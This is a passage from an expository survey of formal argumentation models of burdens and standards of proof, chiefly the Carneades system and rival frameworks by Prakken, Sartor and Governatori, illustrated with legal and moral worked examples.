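| Both are applicable and the Quaker argument has priority | acceptable | acceptable | not acceptable |
| Both are applicable and neither has priority | acceptable | not acceptable | not acceptable |
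| Both are applicable and the Republican argument has priority | acceptable | not acceptable | not acceptable |

The best-argument standard compares only the strongest argument on each side, so ten weak arguments that Nixon was a dove would not outweigh one stronger argument that he was not.

The standard for a statement's denial is the complement of the original standard, which is the same test with the pro and con arguments switched. Under the complement of best argument, "Nixon was not a dove" is acceptable if some applicable argument against his being a dove has priority over every applicable argument for it. This condition holds in the last row of the table. When neither argument has priority, neither the statement nor its denial is acceptable.

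Gordon and colleagues also prove that a statement and its denial cannot both be acceptable under best argument or dialectical validity. Under best argument, a pro and a con argument would each need priority over the other. Under dialectical validity, the statement requires that no con argument be applicable, while its denial requires at least one. Under the scintilla standard, however, both are acceptable whenever each side has an applicable argument. The standard is therefore suitable for deciding whether an issue deserves a hearing, but not for deciding the issue itself.

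The guarantee does not rule out every kind of contradiction. The program can detect whether two statements are identical or one denies the other, but it does not analyze their meaning. It could therefore classify both "the dress was entirely red" and "the dress was entirely blue" as acceptable. Two arguments can also rely on opposite assumptions, as long as nobody questions those assumptions.

A tie can affect statements far from where it occurs. Gordon redrew a chart of the evidence in *Commonwealth v. Umilian*, a 1901 Massachusetts case about a killing, and applied the best argument standard throughout. One statement low in the chart had equally strong arguments on both sides, so it was not acceptable. A statement above it had only one supporting argument, which relied on the tied statement, so it failed as well. The next statement up survived because it had two other pro arguments, each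 stronger than the only applicable argument against it, and the accusation at the top of the chart remained acceptable. (Logicians disagree about whether a tied statement should drop out so completely.)

### Critical questions as premises

Theorists had disagreed over whether merely asking a critical question shifts the burden of proof. Gordon and colleagues use the difference between assumptions and exceptions to represent these questions, adding each one to the argument as a further premise and choosing its type. For the engineer who says that a footbridge is safe, the result is as follows.

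| Premise | Type | Effect if a critic only asks about it |
|---|---|---|
| She is an expert in the relevant field | Ordinary premise | None, since it needed support already |
| She asserts that the bridge is safe | Ordinary premise | None, since it needed support already |
| She is a credible expert | Assumption | The argument fails until someone supports the premise |
| Her opinion is based on evidence | Assumption | The argument fails until someone supports the premise |
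| She is not trustworthy | Exception | None, since the critic needs an argument |
| Other experts disagree with her | Exception | None, since the critic needs an argument |

Experts are generally credible in their own fields and typically have evidence for what they say, so it makes sense to assume both until someone questions either one. For the exceptions, Gordon and colleagues apply the principle that the burden should fall on whoever has better access to the evidence. A critic can point to a case in which the engineer was unreliable, but her supporters can hardly prove that there has never been one.

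They regard the choice of type as a policy decision that may differ between fields. For example, a safety agency might require anyone who relies on an engineer's report to show, if asked, that the builder did not pay her. Her independence would then be an assumption.

The model gives each question the same effect every time someone raises it. Godden and Walton thought the effect depends on whether the critic is requesting information or making an accusation. The model leaves the rules of the dialogue open, so a rule could accommodate their view by stating that a mere request does not change a statement's status to "questioned". But whoever applied the rule would still have to tell requests from accusations, and people can disagree about that.

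An exception's own standard determines how much a critic must prove to establish it. If the scintilla standard applies to "she is not trustworthy", one applicable argument is enough to defeat the appeal to her expertise, even if there is much better evidence that she is honest. Under the best argument standard, the critic's argument would also need priority over every applicable argument in her defense.

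### A murder trial, stage by stage

The paper's main example is a murder trial that Prakken and Sartor had used earlier. Section 187 of the California Penal Code defines murder as unlawful killing with malice aforethought, and Section 197 makes an exception for self-defense.

The prosecution argues that the defendant committed murder under Section 187. The killing and the malice are ordinary premises. The validity of Section 187 is an assumption, and the argument has an exception in case another rule excludes that section. The defense does not contest the killing or the malice, so both have the status "accepted". For now, every statement has the scintilla standard and no argument has priority over any other. The murder charge has one applicable argument and is therefore acceptable, so the prosecution has met its burden of production.

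The defense replies that Section 197 excludes Section 187 because the defendant acted in self-defense. Its witness testifies that the victim attacked the defendant with a knife. The argument from this testimony has an exception for a witness who is not credible, but nobody has shown that this witness isn't, so the argument is applicable. Self-defense therefore meets the scintilla standard, which makes "another rule excludes Section 187" acceptable too. Because that statement is an exception in the prosecution's argument, the argument is no longer applicable and the murder charge is no longer acceptable. The defense has met its burden of production on self-defense.

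The prosecution now calls a second witness instead of challenging the first one's credibility. The second witness testifies that the defendant had enough time to run away. The claim of self-defense has one applicable argument for it and one against it, and the jury has not ranked them.

In this criminal case, the prosecution has the burden of persuasion on self-defense. Gordon and colleagues represent this by changing the standard for self-defense once the defense has met its burden of production. Under the new standard, which the model defines as the negation of the complement of best argument, self-defense is acceptable unless the best argument against it has priority over the best argument for it. Because neither witness's testimony has priority, self-defense is still acceptable and the murder charge still fails. The prosecution can win only by persuading the jury that its witness's testimony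 is stronger.

In a civil case about the same killing, the defense would have the burden of persuasion on self-defense, and the ordinary best argument standard could represent that burden. The table compares the two cases.

| Jury's view of the testimony | Is self-defense acceptable in the criminal case? | Is it acceptable in the civil case? |
|---|---|---|
| The defense witness's testimony has priority | yes | yes |
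| Neither has priority | yes | no |
| The prosecution witness's testimony has priority | no | no |

The answers differ only in the middle row, where the jury cannot choose between the witnesses, so the burden of persuasion decides the issue. Walton's later formal version of a burden specifies separately which arguer has it and which standard applies. Here, choosing the standard also determines who loses a tie.

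The criminal standard applies to self-defense only after the defense has produced some evidence. If it applied from the start, a defendant could defeat the charge just by alleging self-defense. The claim would be acceptable even with no evidence for it, since there would be no argument against it to take priority. Changing the standard later prevents this, but a smaller problem remains. If the prosecution proves that the defense witness lied and calls no witness of its own, nothing supports self-defense, but it still meets the criminal standard because nothing opposes it. Requiring self-defense to meet the scintilla standard as well could solve this.

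Gordon and colleagues mention the O.J. Simpson trials to show how much it can matter which side has the burden. The comparison is loose, because Simpson did not plead self-defense and his accusers had the burden of persuasion in both trials. The accusers had to meet a different standard in each trial, but the paper's example does not model this, since it changes only the standard for self-defense.

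### Earlier models and the legal standards

Despite the legal example, Gordon and colleagues do not claim that any of their three standards adequately models a legal one. They leave proof beyond a reasonable doubt to future research, but mention Prakken and Sartor's suggestion to use the best argument standard and give one argument priority over another only if it is sufficiently stronger.

An earlier version of the model, in Gordon and Walton's *The Carneades Argumentation Framework* (2006), used more of the legal names, including "preponderance of the evidence" and "beyond reasonable doubt". Gordon and Walton denied that their definitions fully captured the legal meanings. Their reasonable doubt standard required every pro argument to be applicable and no con argument to be. This would be a strange rule for a court, because if a prosecutor with an overwhelming case called one more witness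 who turned out to be lying, the charge would fail even though the other evidence was as good as before. The 2007 paper drops this standard. *Argumentation and Standards of Proof* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon 2007) notes that the preponderance standard became "best argument".

The 2007 paper also fixed a problem with ordinary premises. In the 2006 version, an ordinary premise failed if nobody had disputed it, even if there was good evidence for it, so an opponent could block an argument by staying silent.

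Several older systems contributed to Carneades. Gordon's *The Pleadings Game* modeled civil pleading, in which the parties to a lawsuit set out their claims and answers before trial. He tested it on examples from American commercial law. It tracked the status of statements but had no burdens or standards of proof. Zeno, which Gordon and Nikos Karacapilidis built in the 1990s, had five standards of proof, but it was designed to help groups decide what to do. Two of the standards compared options. An option met "best choice" if the group's stated preferences favored it over every alternative, and "no better alternative" if they favored no other option over it.

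The standards of proof in Carneades come from a computer model of legal argument by Kathleen Freeman and Arthur Farley, also from the 1990s. According to Atkinson and Bench-Capon, that model graded arguments by the kind of rule they used. In the simplest cases, an argument was credible if its premises gave some reason to believe the conclusion, strong if they usually implied it, and valid if they strictly implied it. Dialectical validity required at least a credible argument, proof beyond a reasonable doubt required a strong one, and the still higher standard of "beyond doubt" required a valid one. All three standards also required that the other side's arguments be defeated.

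The 2007 version of Carneades has no such minimum. Its standards compare arguments with each other, so a single weak argument can meet all of them if nobody answers it. Suppose someone concludes that nobody is home because the drive is empty, and no one has noticed the radio yet. In Carneades, this conclusion meets even dialectical validity. In Freeman and Farley's model, it would meet dialectical validity but not proof beyond a reasonable doubt if an empty drive gives only some reason to think that the family is out. A fire crew that wants stronger evidence before it skips the bedrooms needs a standard that measures how strong an argument is on its own. Later versions of Carneades added numerical weights that make this possible.

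## Carneades with numbers: thresholds for weight, margin and remaining doubt

In *A Formal Model of Legal Proof Standards and Burdens* (2009), Gordon and Walton replaced the ranking of arguments in Carneades with numbers assigned by the audience, meaning whoever judges the arguments. In court, the audience is the judge or jury. In other disputes, it may be a neutral third party or the person someone is trying to persuade.

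The model represents an audience by a consistent set of statements it assumes and a weight from 0 to 1 for how strong it finds each argument. Two audiences can therefore reach different answers from the same arguments.

Arguments now have only ordinary premises and exceptions, and the audience's assumptions determine which of these need support. A premise holds if the audience assumes it and fails if the audience assumes its denial, regardless of the arguments for it. If the audience assumes neither, the premise holds only if the arguments for it meet its own standard of proof. An exception defeats the argument if the audience assumes it, or if the audience has no view and the arguments for the exception meet its standard.

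### The four standards

Each standard in the table adds a requirement to the one above it. "Pro" is the weight of the heaviest applicable argument for the claim, and "con" is the weight of the heaviest applicable argument against it, or 0 if there is none.

| Standard | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | There is at least one applicable pro argument |
| Preponderance of the evidence | pro > con |
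| Clear and convincing evidence | pro > α and pro − con > β |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | con < γ |

The thresholds α, β and γ each rule out a different weakness in a case. Suppose α is 0.6 and both β and γ are 0.3. A pro weight of 0.2 against a con weight of 0.1 meets the preponderance standard but fails α, because even the stronger argument is weak. A pro weight of 0.9 against a con weight of 0.8 passes α but fails β, because the arguments are almost equally strong. A pro weight of 0.9 against a con weight of 0.4 passes both but fails γ, because the con argument is still too strong to ignore.

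A weak argument can no longer meet every standard just because nobody has answered it, as it could in the 2007 version. If the fire crew gives the argument from the empty drive a weight of 0.4, the conclusion that nobody is home meets the preponderance standard but not the clear and convincing evidence standard.

Gordon and Walton leave the values of α, β and γ to the rules of the dialogue, which may differ from one kind of case to another. Comparing how harmful different errors are gave a threshold for criminal verdicts, but it does not help here, because that calculation produces a probability and these weights are not probabilities. Whoever writes the rules has to choose the thresholds in some other way, perhaps by testing them on cases where people already agree about the answer.

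The standards also define the burdens. A party meets the burden of production on a statement if the statement passes the scintilla standard. Gordon and Walton anticipate the objection that even a worthless argument would then meet the burden, and reply that critics can expose and attack its hidden premises. Their reply doesn't cover an argument whose premises are all true but whose weight, according to the audience, is only 0.01. Such an argument still meets the burden, because the scintilla standard ignores weight.

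To meet the burden of persuasion, a party has to satisfy the statement's full standard of proof at the end of the dispute. An advocate estimates the tactical burden by applying the same standard to the arguments made so far. In a trial she has to guess how much weight the jurors give each argument, since they do not reveal this during the case.

### A moral argument, worked through

Take the claim that buying factory-farmed chicken is wrong, and suppose that two arguments bear on it.

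The pro argument has two premises: factory farming causes the birds severe suffering, and it is wrong to pay for severe suffering to get a small benefit. Its exception is that one purchase does not change how many birds farmers raise. The audience accepts both premises, has no view on the exception, and gives the argument a weight of 0.75.

The con argument is that people may eat foods that are central to their way of life. A family that has always gathered once a week over roast chicken might make this argument. The audience accepts the argument's premises too, but gives it a weight of only 0.40.

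Nobody has yet argued for the exception, so both arguments are applicable. With α at 0.6 and both β and γ at 0.3, the results are:

- **Preponderance:** 0.75 is greater than 0.40, so the claim passes.
- **Clear and convincing:** 0.75 is greater than 0.6, and the margin of 0.35 is greater than 0.3, so the claim passes.
- **Beyond reasonable doubt:** 0.40 is not less than 0.3, so the claim fails.

More evidence of how badly the birds suffer would not change the last result, because even if it raised the pro weight to 1, the con weight would still be 0.40. The claim can meet the strictest standard only if someone answers the con argument, for example by pointing out that the family could gather over a different meal. If that persuades the audience to lower the con weight to 0.25, the claim meets the standard.

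Now suppose a shopper argues for the exception. He says supermarkets order chicken by the crate, so the order stays the same whether or not he buys one. If this argument meets the exception's standard of proof, the pro argument, with its weight of 0.75, is no longer applicable. The claim has no other support, so it fails even the scintilla standard. The opposite claim, that buying the chicken is not wrong, meets the preponderance standard because it now has the only applicable argument, but that argument's weight of 0.40 is too low for clear and convincing evidence.

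The standard for the exception can therefore decide the dispute. Suppose someone replies to the shopper that supermarkets do reduce their orders when enough people stop buying, and that he can't know whether his purchase is the one that makes the difference. The audience gives the shopper's argument 0.50 and the reply 0.55. The exception still defeats the pro argument under the scintilla standard, but under preponderance it does not, and the pro argument counts at its full weight.

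The audience may instead doubt the moral premise. Suppose nobody has proved the exception, but the audience no longer assumes that it is wrong to pay for severe suffering to get a small benefit, and doesn't assume the opposite either. The premise now needs its own argument, and the claim again fails every standard until someone gives one.

A supporter of the claim might argue that it would be wrong to pay someone to torment a dog for a minor pleasure, and that a chicken's suffering matters in the same way. An opponent might reply that morality protects only those who can follow moral rules. Suppose the audience gives these arguments weights of 0.70 and 0.45. If the standard for the premise is preponderance, the premise is acceptable, and the original claim passes the same standards as before. If the standard is clear and convincing evidence, the margin of 0.25 is too small, so the premise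 fails, and so does the claim that depends on it.

Once the premise has passed, the pro argument counts at 0.75, just as it did when nobody doubted the premise. The audience can lower the weight, but the model doesn't require this. In a probability calculation, by contrast, each uncertain premise makes an argument less secure, as in the conjunction problem. A strict standard for the conclusion may therefore achieve little if the standard for the premises is weak.

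### Why the heaviest argument counts and not the total

The model compares only the heaviest argument on each side because, as Gordon and Walton point out, arguments for the same claim may not be independent. For example, someone could split the argument about suffering into three: the birds grow too fast to walk properly, they have little room, and their litter burns their feet. If the model added up weights, this split could make the case look stronger without adding much to it.

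Accrual is the combination of several arguments for one claim. In *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning* (2005), Prakken proposed three principles that any account of accrual should satisfy.

The first is that a combination is sometimes weaker than its parts. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, but a runner may find the combination less unpleasant than either alone, or even enjoy it. In another of his examples, two witnesses agree, but they belong to a group whose members are more likely to back each other up when they are lying, so their agreement weakens their testimony. The strengths of the parts therefore do not generally determine the strength of the combination.

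Prakken's second principle is that a combination of reasons replaces the individual reasons. Suppose heat and rain together give a runner a weaker reason to stay in than rain alone, and her not having run for two days outweighs that combined reason. She should not then stay in because of the rain alone, since that would ignore the heat.

Under the third principle, flawed reasons do not enter the combination. If one of two witnesses was hallucinating, only the other's testimony should count.

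Gordon and Walton let the audience decide how combining arguments affects their weight. If two witnesses agree and each one's testimony has a weight of 0.5, someone can merge the two arguments into one with two premises, and the audience gives the new argument its own weight. That weight would normally be above 0.5, but it would be below 0.5 if the witnesses tend to support each other's lies.

Gordon and Walton hold that their model satisfies all three principles, but this depends on people managing the arguments carefully. If the two original arguments stay in the graph beside a merged one with a weight of 0.3, the greatest weight is still 0.5 and the merged argument has no effect, so someone has to remove the originals. If one witness then turns out to be unreliable, the merged argument fails because one of its premises does, and someone has to put the other witness's argument back. With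 ten reasons, there are 1,013 combinations of two or more, and the audience might need to judge any of them.

In Prakken's own method, people first test each reason separately, then combine the ones that survive and compare the two sides. In one of his examples, four witnesses say something is true and two say it is false. Two of the four turn out to have conferred with each other, and one of the other two has lied in earlier testimony. That leaves two witnesses against one. Someone must still judge which side is stronger, and Prakken allows that the single witness could win.

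Counting only the heaviest argument is a drawback when many modest reasons point the same way. An audience less moved by the birds' suffering might give that argument a weight of only 0.35. It might also give 0.35 each to three more arguments against buying the chicken, about pollution, the spread of drug-resistant bacteria, and injuries to slaughterhouse workers. The con argument still has a weight of 0.40, so the claim fails the preponderance standard, although many people would think that four such reasons outweigh a slightly stronger one.

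Adding the four weights would give 1.40, which errs in the other direction by overstating the support. All four arguments are open to the same exception. If one purchase does not affect how many birds farmers raise, it does not affect pollution, bacteria or injuries either. The best the audience can do is merge the four into one argument and weigh that. If it gives the merged argument 0.60, the claim meets the preponderance standard. When a claim fails under this model, it is therefore worth checking whether its support is too weak or nobody has combined the arguments.

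In the 1990s, Bart Verheij drew attention to the problem that one argument may defeat each of two others separately but lose to them together. He was surprised that the philosopher John Pollock denied that arguments accrue after finding it natural to suppose that they do.

Philosophers call an argument that weighs separate reasons "conductive". Fischer, in *Issues in conductive argument weight*, thinks they can learn from how researchers in AI and law treat weight. Ideas have also passed from informal logic to AI and law. Walton and Gordon (2015), in *Formalizing Informal Logic*, used Carneades to represent ideas from informal logic. Selinger and Koszowy (2016), in *Carneades as a Framework for Informal Logic*, then suggested developing or revising the system's notion of sufficiency and its use of proof standards to evaluate conductive arguments.

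### Why the weights are not probabilities

Gordon and Walton give two reasons for not treating the legal standards as probabilities, such as 0.51 for preponderance and 0.81 for proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

More importantly, probability theory needs statistical knowledge, including how likely a claim was before the evidence and how likely it is given each piece of evidence. People argue about facts largely because they lack such knowledge, so a method that required it would be useless for settling their disputes.

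Their second reason is that arguments for and against a claim are rarely independent, so a way of combining them cannot assume independence.

Probabilists have a good answer to the second reason, because probability theory does not require independence. Prakken describes how a Bayesian network, a diagram of how claims depend on each other, handles reasons that interact. For a claim with two possible reasons, it has a table of four probabilities: one for when both reasons are present, one for each reason alone, and one for neither. If two witnesses who agree are less credible than one, the table can give the claim a lower probability when both testify than when only one does. However, a claim with ten possible reasons needs 1,024 probabilities, and people short of information may have no basis for most of them. An audience that has to judge merged arguments in Carneades faces much the same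 problem, though.

In answer to the first reason, a probability can express a person's degree of belief and need not come from statistics. An audience that can give an argument a weight of 0.75 could presumably say how confident it is in the conclusion. Probabilities also have a clearer meaning than weights. If someone gives a probability of 0.75 to each of many factual claims, about three quarters of them should turn out to be true. No similar check exists for weights. Two audiences that find an argument equally strong may give it weights of 0.75 and 0.55, so with α at 0.6 the claim could pass for one audience and fail for the other.

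Gordon and Walton's first reason is stronger for moral premises. Probabilities are attractive because they can be checked against how often similar claims have turned out to be true, and nobody can count that for claims like "it is wrong to pay for severe suffering for a small benefit".

Weights can also show that both sides of a dispute are strong, or that both are weak, which a single probability cannot. The pro and con arguments about chicken have weights of 0.75 and 0.40, which add up to 1.15, whereas the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1. If the weights also had to add up to 1, each threshold would only set a minimum for the pro weight: 0.6 for α, 0.65 for β and 0.7 for γ. Each standard would then reduce to the highest minimum it includes, so clear and convincing evidence would mean a probability above 0.65, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt would mean one above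 0.7.

The two approaches can work together. Grabmair, Gordon and Walton, in *Probabilistic Semantics for the Carneades Argument Model Using Bayesian Networks*, translate Carneades into a Bayesian network. In their example, a farmer is accused in a lawsuit of burning down his brother's farm, and the remaining question is whether he had a motive. The argument that he may have wanted revenge because his brother had stolen a sheep from him has a weight of 0.6. The argument against a motive, that brothers tend to be loyal, has a weight of 0.4. At first every probability in the network is 0 or 1, and the network gives the same answer as Carneades.

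Grabmair and colleagues then add uncertainty about the audience. Suppose the farmer's lawyer thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the jury will accept that the brother stole the sheep, and a 0.6 chance that it will accept revenge as a plausible motive. If the two are independent, as they are in the network, the argument for a motive has a 0.48 chance of being applicable. Because this is the heavier argument, the chance that the jury will find the motive proved by a preponderance of the evidence is also 0.48. This figure can help the lawyer decide whether to settle, but it is the probability that the jury will accept the claim, not the probability that the farmer had a motive. The arguments' weights, 0.6 and 0.4, are still not probabilities.

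### Later versions: balancing several options

In the 2009 model, an argument counts at full weight if all its premises hold and not at all if one of them fails. This rule fits many practical decisions poorly. A car that turns out to be less safe than its seller claimed may still be worth buying for its price.

Gordon and Walton (2016), in *Formalizing Balancing Arguments*, rebuilt the model to handle such cases, and Carneades 4 implements the result. An issue can now have any number of options, and an argument against one option is an argument for another. Each argumentation scheme has a weighing function that calculates an argument's weight, partly from which of its premises hold, so the audience no longer assigns weights directly. A failed premise can weaken or even strengthen the argument without defeating it, but an exception still reduces its weight to 0.

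One possible weighing function is a weighted sum. Suppose a family is choosing its weekly meal, and the scheme assigns a weight of 0.4 to avoiding severe suffering and 0.2 each to a low price, little pollution and keeping the family's tradition.

| Option | Premises that hold | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Factory-farmed chicken | price, tradition | 0.4 |
| Higher-welfare chicken | suffering, tradition | 0.6 |
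| Lentils | suffering, price, pollution | 0.8 |

Lentils meet the preponderance standard. The smaller reasons, price and pollution, matter here, because without them lentils would have a weight of only 0.4. With the earlier thresholds, lentils do not meet the clear and convincing standard, because their margin over higher-welfare chicken is only 0.2. If someone shows that the higher-welfare birds also suffer severely, the weight of that option drops to 0.2. The nearest rival is then factory-farmed chicken at 0.4, and lentils meet the clear and convincing standard. They still fail the strictest standard, because the weight of factory-farmed chicken is above γ.

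A weighted sum makes it easier to treat similar decisions alike, because everyone who uses the scheme applies the same criteria and weights. It also gives whoever designs the scheme much of the power that the audience had in 2009. It brings back the problem of reasons that are not independent, unless the designer accounts for their dependence in the function.

Walton and Gordon (2017), in *Cumulative Arguments in Artificial Intelligence and Informal Logic*, keep the standards with α, β and γ but use a simpler weighing function for arguments that build up piece by piece. An argument's weight is the share of its premises that hold. They test this on an example from the philosopher Carneades, in which a man sees something coiled in a dark room and jumps over it in case it is a snake. It doesn't move, but snakes can be motionless when cold, so he prods it with a stick. It still doesn't move.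 Only one of the three premises for "it is a snake" holds, which gives that argument a weight of about 0.33. The argument for "it is a rope" wins with a weight of 1, because all three of its premises hold.

The answer here is sensible, but the function counts every premise equally, so looking like a rope matters as much as lying still when prodded. It can also give a higher weight to an argument with less evidence. An argument whose only premise holds has a weight of 1, while an argument with nine good premises out of ten has a weight of 0.9.

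Walton and Gordon handle Prakken's jogging example by writing a separate argument for the combination of heat and rain. This argument for going has both as premises and weighs 1. The two arguments for staying in weigh 0.5 each, because only half the premises of each hold. The runner therefore goes out, as Prakken's first principle allows, but only because someone foresaw the combination and wrote an argument for it.

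They also concede that their model cannot add up separate arguments that use different schemes. Suppose someone recommends a film because a good cinema is showing it, because its director is famous, and because it resembles a film that won an Oscar. To combine these three kinds of argument, someone has to design a single scheme for choosing films, with each consideration as a premise. This is feasible when people face the same kind of decision repeatedly, but much less so for a moral argument that mixes an analogy, an expert's opinion and a principle in a way nobody has planned for.

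Gordon (2018) includes other weighing functions in *Defining argument weighing functions*, some of which depend on an argument's date or on the authority of its scheme. Yu, Cai and colleagues formalize an ethical theory of weighted reasons in *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* and work out when different definitions of a permissible action agree.

The 2016 model also allows arguments to form cycles, which the 2007 version excluded. It labels each statement "in", "out" or "undecided". The program starts with everything undecided and fills in labels until nothing more changes. If Ana and Ben each call the other a liar and there is no other evidence, both accusations can stay undecided.

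Gordon and Walton conjectured that this process is monotonic, meaning roughly that starting with more labels filled in never changes or removes a label the program would otherwise have reached. Monotonicity would guarantee a single most cautious answer. *Modelling Accrual of Arguments in ASPIC+* (Prakken 2019) gives a counterexample, using a standard of proof under which an option can pass only if no rival is already "in". The option with the stronger argument wins if the program starts with no labels, but the weaker option wins if it is already "in" at the start.

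The standards with α, β and γ do not depend on whether a rival is already "in", so this counterexample does not apply to them directly. But the 2016 model allows any standard of proof, and Prakken's example shows that with some standards a unique answer is no longer guaranteed. His alternative keeps Gordon's idea of combining only the arguments that survive criticism, but uses it in a different formal system.

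## Objections to Carneades and rival formal models

Carneades treats every statement that fails its standard of proof as not acceptable. Critics think this hides the difference between a refuted claim and one that remains in serious doubt. Some of them have built models that keep the difference, and these models can give different results for the same arguments.

### Default and inverted burdens

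The most detailed objection came in 2011 from Henry Prakken, who had helped design Carneades, and Giovanni Sartor. Their paper *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation* distinguished two kinds of burden of persuasion.

A default burden comes with a party's main claim and normally extends to whatever the party says in support of it. If the party doesn't meet the burden, the claim is merely unproved, and a judge may have no opinion on whether it is true. An inverted burden is one the law places on a point in the other side's answer. If that side doesn't meet it, the judge must accept the opposite of that point.

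In their example, a patient seeks compensation on the ground that a doctor's negligence injured him. They report that Italian law requires the doctor to prove that she was not negligent. The table compares the outcome of this inverted burden under the preponderance standard with the outcome if the patient had a default burden to prove negligence.

| Weight of the argument that she was negligent | Weight of the argument that she was not | Default burden on the patient | Inverted burden on the doctor |
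|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Negligent | Negligent |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Undecided, so no compensation | Negligent, so compensation |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Not negligent | Not negligent |

Carneades can produce the same verdicts in the middle row. To put the burden on the doctor, a user enters "she was not negligent" as an exception to the patient's argument. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the exception fails and the patient wins. But "she was negligent" does not become acceptable, so no further argument can rely on it. This isn't obviously a defect, because a tie may justify making the doctor pay the patient but is a poor reason to suspend her for unproved negligence.

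Prakken and Sartor first object that Carneades treats burdens and standards as independent of each other. In law, one side first gets the burden on an issue, and the standard then applies only to that side's statement. In the 2009 version of Carneades, if a murder trial ends with the self-defense claim acceptable, the accused counts as having met a burden of persuasion, even though that burden was on the prosecution. The verdict is right, but using the model to explain it would misdescribe the law.

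The second complaint is that users have to redraw the argument graph during a trial, as Gordon and Walton themselves had noted. At first, self-defense is an exception to the murder charge, as in the 2007 paper's example. Suppose each side has called a witness and the jury cannot choose between them. Self-defense then fails its standard, so the exception doesn't apply and the murder charge stands, although the jury has a reasonable doubt. To get an acquittal, the user has to replace the exception with an ordinary premise, "he did not act in self-defense", which the prosecution must support.

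That change causes a new problem. If the prosecution shows that the defense witness lied and offers no other argument about self-defense, nothing supports the new premise, so the charge fails even though the defense has collapsed. The 2007 version had a similar gap, but requiring at least one applicable argument for self-defense is enough to fix it. The objection therefore shows that Carneades must be applied carefully in such cases, not that it can't give the right verdict.

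### Ambiguity blocking

The wrongful conviction in the unrevised graph results from a more general feature that logicians call ambiguity blocking. If the arguments for and against a claim are equally strong, the claim fails its standard and can no longer weaken any other argument.

Governatori and Maher (2017), in *Annotated Defeasible Logic*, illustrate the effect with a criminal trial. One piece of evidence indicates that the defendant was responsible for a crime, and an equally reliable one indicates that he was not. The law presumes him not guilty unless someone proves he was responsible. It normally pays defendants nothing but compensates those who turn out to be not guilty.

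Under ambiguity blocking, the claim that the defendant was responsible is discarded. Nothing then opposes the presumption of innocence, so "not guilty" is established and he receives compensation. Under ambiguity propagation, doubt about a claim spreads to whatever depends on it, so both his guilt and his compensation remain in doubt.

Governatori and Maher find both results unsatisfactory. The first compensates a defendant whose innocence nobody has shown, and the second leaves his compensation undecided. In their own logic, each rule can set a standard of proof for each of its premises. The compensation rule can require proof of "not guilty" under propagation, which they consider the better model of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, while blocking applies to compensation itself. The defendant then gets no compensation, because he has not proved "not guilty" to that standard. Governatori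 and Rotolo (2023), in *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning*, also hold that criminal law needs both blocking and propagation within one logic.

Gordon and colleagues defended ambiguity blocking on procedural grounds. On their view, a tied claim is not ambiguous once it has a standard of proof. Choosing the best argument standard for a claim means deciding that its proponent loses a tie, so an argument that relies on the tied claim should not count. They attribute the opposing intuition to the logicians Makinson and Schlechta, who think that such an argument is like a zombie, not fully dead, and should still be able to interfere with other arguments.

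The procedural defense is convincing about the acquittal. The prosecution had to prove responsibility and failed, and a logic that leaves guilt undecided needs a further rule requiring acquittal. The defense is much less convincing about compensation, where failure to prove guilt substitutes for proof of innocence. A stricter standard for "not guilty" would not help in Carneades, because once the argument from responsibility no longer counts, no argument opposes the presumption, which then meets even the reasonable doubt standard if it has enough weight.

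Governatori and Maher's logic also offers a choice about whether to allow team defeat, in which several arguments together defeat the opposing ones. Suppose a photograph and a thermometer reading indicate that a path was icy, while a passerby's memory and a weather forecast indicate that it was not. The photograph is better evidence than the memory, and the thermometer is better evidence than the forecast, but nobody can rank the other pairs. In the 2007 version of Carneades, "the path was icy" fails the best argument standard because no single argument for it has priority over both opposing arguments. Under team defeat it succeeds because, for each opposing argument, some argument for it has priority.

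### Building the standard into defeat

Many rivals of Carneades build on a theory that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. The theory represents a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which ones defeat which others, then determines which arguments someone can accept together. The ASPIC+ framework supplies the details that Dung left out. It constructs the arguments from premises and rules and works out the defeats.

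Prakken and Sartor propose putting the standard of proof into the ASPIC+ definition of defeat. An argument for a claim with a default burden wins only if it is stronger than its opponent by a required margin. If it is equally strong, or stronger by less than the margin, the two arguments defeat each other and the issue stays undecided. They call this "defensible", a term that had a different meaning in the 2007 Carneades paper. The margin for preponderance is 0. In an example about self-defense, with weights from 0 to 1, they use a margin of 0.8 for proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

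| Weight of the argument for self-defense | Weight of the prosecution's argument against it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | No self-defense, so the court punishes |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Undecided, so the prosecution has not proved its case |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Self-defense |

Only the prosecution has to reach the margin, so in the last row an argument stronger by 0.2 is enough for the defense. Nobody has to redraw anything during the trial. The prosecution can also win by discrediting the defense witness, if its attack is strong enough.

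Prakken and Sartor use the numbers only as shorthand for judgments such as "this argument is very much stronger than that one", which a jury could make without calculating. The jury would still have to decide how much stronger is enough.

Prakken and Sartor also only sketch how burdens spread from a claim to the points that support it, and leave the formal rules to future work. Suppose the doctor argues that the operation was risky because the patient had bad circulation, and the medical tests of his circulation conflict. Prakken and Sartor think she should have an inverted burden on the risk and the circulation too, since both support her claim that she was not negligent. A tie between the tests would then count against her.

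### Settling doubts in two stages

Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, address this problem by labelling every argument twice. The first stage ignores burdens of persuasion. An argument is "in" if all its attackers are "out", "out" if at least one attacker is "in", and otherwise undecided. The second stage keeps the "in" and "out" labels and uses the burdens to settle undecided arguments where possible.

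In one of their examples, a woman intentionally shot and killed a robber in her house. The evidence conflicts on whether he was threatening her with a gun or running away. After the first stage, the arguments about the threat, self-defense and murder are all undecided. The prosecution has the burden of showing that she did not act in self-defense, and its argument depends on the disputed claim that there was no threat. The second stage therefore labels that argument "out". The argument for self-defense becomes "in" and the argument for murder becomes "out", so the court should acquit.

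In this model, an argument meets a burden of persuasion only if it defeats the opposing arguments and none of its own steps remains in doubt. If the prosecution's case against self-defense relies on a witness who may be unreliable, the prosecution fails, however damaging the testimony would be if true.

The method can also be used when each side of a case has a burden of proof. Suppose the patient must prove liability, the doctor must prove that she was not negligent, and it is uncertain whether she followed the medical guidelines. The second stage first resolves negligence against the doctor and then makes her liable.

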